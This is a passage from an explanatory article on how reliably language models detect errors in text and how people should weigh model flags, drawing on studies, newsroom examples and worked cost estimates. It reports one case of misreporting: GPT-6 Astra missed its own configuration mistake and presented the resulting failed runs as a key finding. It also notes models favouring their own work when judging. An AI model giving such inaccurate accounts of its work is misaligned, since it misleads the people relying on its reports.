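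In another experiment, Tsui altered the same Llama model's internal activity to resemble its activity when the error was in a user's message. Its success on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the error's place in the conversation causes part of the failure. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for a mathematical reason why writing a wrong token would make it harder for the model to detect the error.

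Models that reason before answering have little or no blind spot. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, for example, solved 91.6% of the school problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. Many current chatbots reason in this way, so the average of 64.5% is a poor estimate for them.

### Two remedies for the blind spot

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. But every item contained an error, so the test did not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Most commercial models also don't let users add words to a reply and have the model continue from there.

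A more practical remedy is to paste the answer into a fresh session, where the model receives it as part of the user's message. The table suggests a large benefit, but most of the errors in it were not the model's own. The benefit may be smaller for the model's own errors, because a model that makes a mistake unprompted may not know the right answer.

Studying real mistakes requires people to agree on what counts as one. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a collection of real errors made by language models. Its tasks were hard enough that strong models made mistakes, but people could objectively judge the answers right or wrong. Earlier tests had often used subjective tasks or covered only a few types of error.

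Tsui took real mistakes from other collections and presented each one to the model that had made it, as if a user had written it. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes. On factual mistakes, a small Llama model corrected 10.8% of 130 and a small Qwen model 5.3% of 76. Tsui treats these figures as the minimum share of mistakes that the models had the information to correct, since a model may miss the rest either because it lacks the information or because it doesn't use it.

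So a fresh session removes one obstacle but adds no knowledge. If a model gave 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Games because it had learned that date, it will probably accept 2020 in a new conversation too. The models in this test were small, and larger ones may catch more of their own mistakes.

### Judging its own work

A model's finished work often needs someone to check it. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

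In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It missed this mistake and presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Every number in its report could have been accurate, so checking the figures alone would not have revealed the problem.

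Models can also favour their own work over someone else's. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could increase it.

The preference isn't always strong. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Story quality is a matter of taste, so this result is weak evidence of how models treat factual mistakes.

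Self-preference could still affect how a model checks someone else's text, because the model writes the corrections it proposes. If a user asks the same model whether the original sentence or its correction is better, it may favour the correction because it wrote it, whether or not the correction is better. Tsui suggests passing a model's output to another model, which would receive it as someone else's text, but does not test this.

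### When the second model is wrong too

A second model can make the same mistakes as the first. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false claims more often than expected by chance.

Two models can also disagree and both be wrong. A post on a personal website, *the model is the stale one*, describes how two Anthropic models reviewed a page listing model releases. Claude Fable 5 cut the list to a single release, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected a release that Fable 5 had kept. The page was correct. The official documentation had changed after the models' training, and both relied on their older knowledge instead of the page.

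This is one person's anecdote, but it shows why a user can't settle a disagreement between models by picking the more convincing one. Both models erred because their knowledge was outdated, even though they suggested different corrections. A third model with the same outdated knowledge would not have helped, but the current documentation settled the question.

### Quotations and attempts to refute a flag

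If the model must give a quotation for each flag, an ordinary program can check that quotation. In Verma's legal test, when a paragraph quoted the case directly, a text search would have exposed most of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted. But Verma did not test whether requiring quotations would reduce false alarms.

A search program can confirm that a model didn't invent a quotation, but not that the quotation contradicts the claim being checked. For example, a model could quote "Tokyo 2020" from the organisers' pages as evidence against the claim that the Games took place in 2021, even though "Tokyo 2020" is only the name of the Games.

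Another remedy is a second pass that tries to refute each flag. Bianchi and colleagues included such a pass in their scientific checker, but they measured precision only for the two passes together, so the result does not show how much the second one helped.

A second pass could help a lot if it removes mostly false alarms. In the 200-claim example, the first pass flags 4 real errors and about 10 correct claims. Suppose the second pass drops 80% of the false alarms but only 10% of the real errors. That leaves 3.6 real errors and about 2 false alarms on average, so precision rises from 29% to about 65%. If the second pass relies on the same false date as the first, it will keep the false alarm. The second pass also cannot recover the error that the first pass missed.

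### The same check on another day

A model can give different answers to the same question. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), models chose between two options in questions about made-up words. In one experiment, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three rounds for only 32% of the items, compared with 25% for random guesses. Models have little information about made-up words, so their verdicts on facts should be steadier. But the study also found that commercial models' answers can vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

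In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right four times within a family.

Most of that drop is what we would expect from asking four times. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so these models are probably more consistent on text. The test does not ask models to find errors, but a checker is also more likely to make at least one mistake when a document contains hundreds of claims.

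Repeated runs can also change which model looks better. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, the first scores of GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol were too close to separate the models clearly. But over three runs on a set of 25 solvable problems, GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 every time, while GPT-6-Sol missed nine of them at least once. The researchers also repeated two comparisons between newer and older versions about a day later, and only one of the differences appeared again.

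### Counting the votes

This variation can be useful for checking, because each run judges the same claims and a user can decide how many runs must flag a claim before the flag counts. This table applies four such rules to the document with 200 claims and 5 errors. The figures are based on the assumption that each run has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and that its mistakes are independent of those in other runs.

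| A flag counts if it comes from... | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single run | 4.0 | 9.8 | 29% |
| either of two runs | 4.8 | 19.0 | 20% |
| both of two runs | 3.2 | 0.5 | 87% |
| at least two of three runs | 4.5 | 1.4 | 76% |

Accepting a flag from either of two runs finds more errors than a single run but doubles the false alarms. Requiring two of three runs to agree improves on a single run in both respects, but only if the runs make different mistakes.

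In a heart-disease test by Masimov and colleagues, three runs together caught 71% to 80% of the genuine errors, close to the 73% to 80% expected if each run's misses were independent. Each run therefore found many errors that the others missed, though this may be partly because the runs retrieved different passages.

Over four attempts, o3 found a combined 37.8% of the errors in a test on published scientific work. Based on its score on one attempt, four independent attempts would have found 61%, so o3 kept missing many of the same errors.

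False alarms can also repeat across runs. A model whose training data ends before the Tokyo Olympics were rescheduled might flag 2021 as the wrong year in all three runs, and a vote would make this mistake look more certain. Voting removes flags that arise by chance, but correcting an error that comes from the training data takes outside evidence.

### What remains of the difference

A language model's verdict on a claim does not deserve more trust than its answer to a question just because the model is checking text instead of generating it. Both come from the same training, and the model can invent an explanation for its verdict as easily as a fact in an essay.

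The remaining difference between checking and generation is that someone else has supplied the text. That text is in the user's message, where Tsui found that models without reasoning corrected errors most readily. It also stays the same from one run to the next, so a user can compare several verdicts on one sentence. Facts are harder to compare across several generated essays on the same subject, because the essays may have few sentences in common.

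A mistaken flag also does less immediate harm than a false sentence in an essay, because the original text stays the same until someone changes it. But if the model edits the text directly, an invented correction becomes part of the document.

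## What must a person still do with the flags?

A person has to check each flag against evidence before changing the text, and still has to read what the model did not flag. Experiments on people who use a model's verdicts show that both are easy to neglect. A model's help usually makes people more accurate overall, but when the model is wrong, its help can make them less accurate than they would be alone.

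### Convincing explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers judge 20 claims each. The claims were written to fool a checker, and half were true. The table shows how often workers in three of the groups, each of 16 workers, were right.

| What the workers saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT judged correctly | Claims ChatGPT judged wrongly |
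|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| The claim and ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| The claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

On average, ChatGPT's explanations helped workers as much as the passages did, and workers needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, most workers followed it. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they do not seem to have noticed the errors.

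Si and colleagues tried two ways to reduce people's reliance on wrong explanations. One group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and another saw both the passages and the explanation. Both methods reduced that reliance, but neither made people more accurate than showing them the passages alone.

People did about equally well with explanations and with passages, but that result depends on ChatGPT having been right on 78% of the claims. At the rates in the table, explanations beat passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and they beat no help only if it is right more than 35% of the time. On a carefully written text, the share of flags that are right can fall below both thresholds. In the 200-claim example, where 29% of flags are real errors, people would judge about 50% of the flagged claims correctly with explanations, 52% with no help and 61%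 with passages. These are rough estimates from small groups, and people might grow more sceptical after a run of false alarms.

### True headlines that a model calls false

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 2,159 Americans on 40 political headlines. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. It labelled three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and gave uncertain answers on the other 13.

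The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. ChatGPT's checks did not improve discernment, and they rarely gave participants a reason to believe true headlines. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points, mainly because participants believed more of the true headlines.

ChatGPT's mistakes also lowered belief in the true headlines it called false by about 13 points and raised belief in the false headlines it was unsure about by 9 points. The comparison with human fact-checks is not quite fair, because participants who saw ChatGPT's checks knew where they came from, while those who saw human checks did not know who had written them.

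Both experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Current models make fewer mistakes, but people may not have become better at noticing the ones that remain.

### Evidence instead of an argument

Newer studies still find that people follow wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model disagreed, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (plausible range 51% to 78%), so expertise did not prevent the problem.

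The material shown with a verdict seems to matter. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. Participants had the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a model's explanation of the answer.

The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as those with the full article, while people with the explanations caught fewer errors. The model was instructed to justify each answer, even a wrong one, so its explanations leaned towards approval. A model that looks for errors might mislead people in the opposite direction. Irons and colleagues also found early signs that explanations do more harm when the answer is complex, so the full article may be safer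 then.

People will read evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, and put two evidence documents one click away in the same window. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time.

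Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The explanations did not change these rates significantly, but they reduced how much people read. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some participants also trusted evidence more because it contained statistics, even though the researchers had hidden the source of the evidence.

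People are also less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment that found this among 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions. A useful flag therefore includes the passage that settles the claim and a link to its source, so that checking the flag takes little more effort than accepting it.

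### What newsrooms do

*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a chain of checks at VG, Norway's largest newspaper. A model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, then a journalist does, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. Trattner does not report how many of the rejected suggestions were really faulty, so the second model's precision can't be calculated from this figure.

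At the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, reporters write the stories and a model writes a short summary of each. An editor there estimates that the reporter needs a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check the summary, and that a second check by an editor adds a minute or two. Writing the summary by hand takes three to five minutes. The same editor guesses that one summary in ten needs a fix, usually for grammar or a missing point and almost never for an invented fact.

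Nobody timed any of this, and the newspaper and its owner help fund Trattner's research centre. Still, it is plausible that the check is quick because the reporter already knows what happened. Cleveland.com's editor instead hired a specialist to turn other people's reporting into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). That specialist may have to ask the reporter whether a sentence is right.

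Human review and other safeguards do not catch every error. The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite the guardrails. This single case does not establish how often such errors occur.

While these newsrooms mostly check what a model has written, the German magazine Der Spiegel has tried using a model to check its own staff's articles before publication. The magazine has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments but cannot check every article. The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes a tool, still in beta in 2024, that extracts factual statements from an article, checks them using the model's built-in knowledge and the web, and gives each a confidence score. Human fact-checkers then investigate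 the low-scoring statements. The case study gives no figures for errors caught or false alarms, so the tool's value remains unknown.

Some flags don't concern a fact that a person can look up. JournalismAI's *Shomrim’s AI tool flags subtle news distortions* describes a system that looks for slanted tone, opinion and implication in articles, including before publication. A journalist has to use judgment to decide whether such a flag is fair.

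Fact-checking organisations also treat AI as a supporting tool and leave responsibility with people. The European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking* reports this from interviews with fact-checkers and from the guidelines of 18 organisations.

### When is a flag worth following?

Following up a flag makes sense if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the flag is right, *L* is the cost of leaving the error in the text and *c* is the cost of checking the flag. Suppose that a person's time costs $1 a minute. The text's author can settle a flag in two minutes, and an outsider needs 20. This table shows what each spends on average to find one real error.

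| Precision of the flags | Flags checked per real error | Cost to the author | Cost to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | $67 | $667 |
| 11% | 9 | $18 | $182 |
| 29% | 3.4 | $7 | $69 |
| 68% | 1.5 | $3 | $29 |
| 83% | 1.2 | $2 | $24 |

If an error costs $100, the author should follow up every flag in the table. The outsider should do so at a precision of 29% or more, but not at 11%. A wrong drug dose could cost far more than $100, so the outsider should follow up flags on doses even if only 3% of them are right.

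The rule assumes that the person judges every flag correctly. At 29% precision, an outsider gains an average of $9 per flag ($29 of expected benefit minus $20 of time). If the outsider fixes only 80% of the real errors, the gain falls to about $3. If the outsider also accepts 10% of the false alarms, and each new mistake costs $100, the outsider loses about $4 per flag. The share of false alarms accepted may be higher than 10%, since the physicians gave up more than a third of their right answers when the model disagreed.

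Flags on the same text can also take different amounts of time to check. A doubtful date may take a minute, while an alleged gap in a proof may take a day. When time is limited, it makes sense to start with the flags that have the highest *p* × *L* ÷ *c*, even if others are more likely to be right.

Even correct flags can be too many for a person to check. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist who has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years, stopped accepting new reports after 25 November 2026. He writes in *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026) that readers with language models now send reports faster than he can read them, and that he insists on verifying each one himself. In a random sample, the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors that others had already reported. Sending a report takes little effort, but checking it takes Knuth's time, and a repeated flag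 has no value even if it is accurate. He plans to publish updated lists of known errors before he accepts reports again, which should let readers remove the repeats themselves.

### What does silence show?

Suppose a text has three errors, and a model has an independent 60% chance of catching each. It will catch all three only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and none about 6% of the time. On average, it will miss 1.2 errors.

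A reader who sees no flags does not know how many errors there were. If 50 of 100 articles have no errors, 30 have one and 20 have three, the model leaves some of the 50 faulty ones unflagged, and how many depends on its recall.

| Recall | Faulty articles with no error flagged | Chance that an article with no flags has an error |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 50% |
| 9% | 42 | 46% |
| 39% | 23 | 31% |
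| 60% | 13 | 21% |

For simplicity, the last column leaves out false alarms. The 39% is GPT-5.4's recall on errors that researchers planted in newspaper articles. Its recall on errors the newspaper had actually printed may have been as low as 9%, and at that level a lack of flags would be almost no evidence that the text is correct.

Whether a person should still read an unflagged article depends on the stakes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when it pays to check a draft that contains at most one serious error. Checking pays if the chance of an error is above

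*t* ÷ (*L* − *R*)

where *t* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* is the time to fix it and *L* is the time it costs if it gets through. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and undoing the damage later takes ten hours, checking pays whenever the chance of an error is above 0.85%. The errors that a model misses may also be harder for a person to find. But even if finding one took an hour, the threshold would be about 10%, well below the 21% in the last row of the table.

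Too much confidence in a draft can undo this benefit. In an experiment by Lijo, a language model reviewed business briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions understated the drafts' error rate by a factor of ten, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The model was given explicit costs to weigh, so the result is only weak evidence of what people would do. But a person who treats "no errors found" as proof that a text is correct has the same reason to stop checking.

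### What a second pass adds

Repeating the check helps a great deal if each pass misses errors independently of the other passes. The table compares this with a case where the model never detects one error in five, perhaps because it learned the same false date as the author. It catches each of the other errors 75% of the time, so a single pass still finds 60% of all errors.

| Passes | Errors found, independent misses | All three found | Errors found, one in five invisible | All three found |
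|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 22% | 60% | 22% |
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 75% | 42% |
| 3 | 94% | 82% | 79% | 49% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 80% | 51% |

A single pass cannot show which case applies. Real checks often look more like the right-hand side. For example, o3 kept missing many of the same errors in scientific papers across four attempts. Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy, including extra votes, to help models catch omissions in clinical notes, but none made the check usable on individual notes.

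A person can make a better second pass because they may have information that the model lacks. Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about 30% of the errors. A reviewer who caught 30% working alone would raise the share of errors found from 60% to 72%, if the reviewer's misses were independent of the model's.

A person who sees the flags first may no longer check the text independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in settings such as aviation, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. Reading the text before opening the model's list should help, because the reader does not yet know which passages the model left unflagged.

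*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the benefit of a separate human review in SNAP, the American programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. In one scenario, the AI system flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, instead of the 80% in the main scenario. In that case, 17 jurisdictions met their target with reviews of flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when unflagged cases also received ordinary reviews.

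A weakness of the combined method was that flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards, so if the reviewer failed to correct the flagged error, nobody looked again. An editor can make the same mistake by fixing only the flagged sentence in a paragraph and not checking the rest.

### Suspects and certificates

The figures support using a model's flags as a list of possible errors for a person to investigate. The eight Wikipedia editors who tried CLAIRE found contradictions faster with it, and Bayer could use GPT-5's flags because he looked into each one. Full Fact uses a model earlier in the process, to rank the day's claims by how much they deserve a check. According to the newsletter News Machines, Full Fact's staff used one such list to find a newspaper's misreporting of a prostate cancer study. They contacted the study's author, and the newspaper printed a correction.

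A list of possible errors is also useful for text that nobody would otherwise check, like the articles that Der Spiegel's fact-checkers have no time for. Any real error on the list is a gain, provided that someone verifies the flag.

Letting the model apply its own corrections is much harder to justify, because false alarms would become new errors. In the 200-claim example, the text would end up with about 11 errors instead of five.

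The figures do not justify certifying a text as accurate either. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of the claims a model passes are false, someone would have to verify about 300 of those claims, chosen at random, and find them all true. The result would apply only to that model and that kind of text, and a document with 200 passed claims could still contain two false ones.
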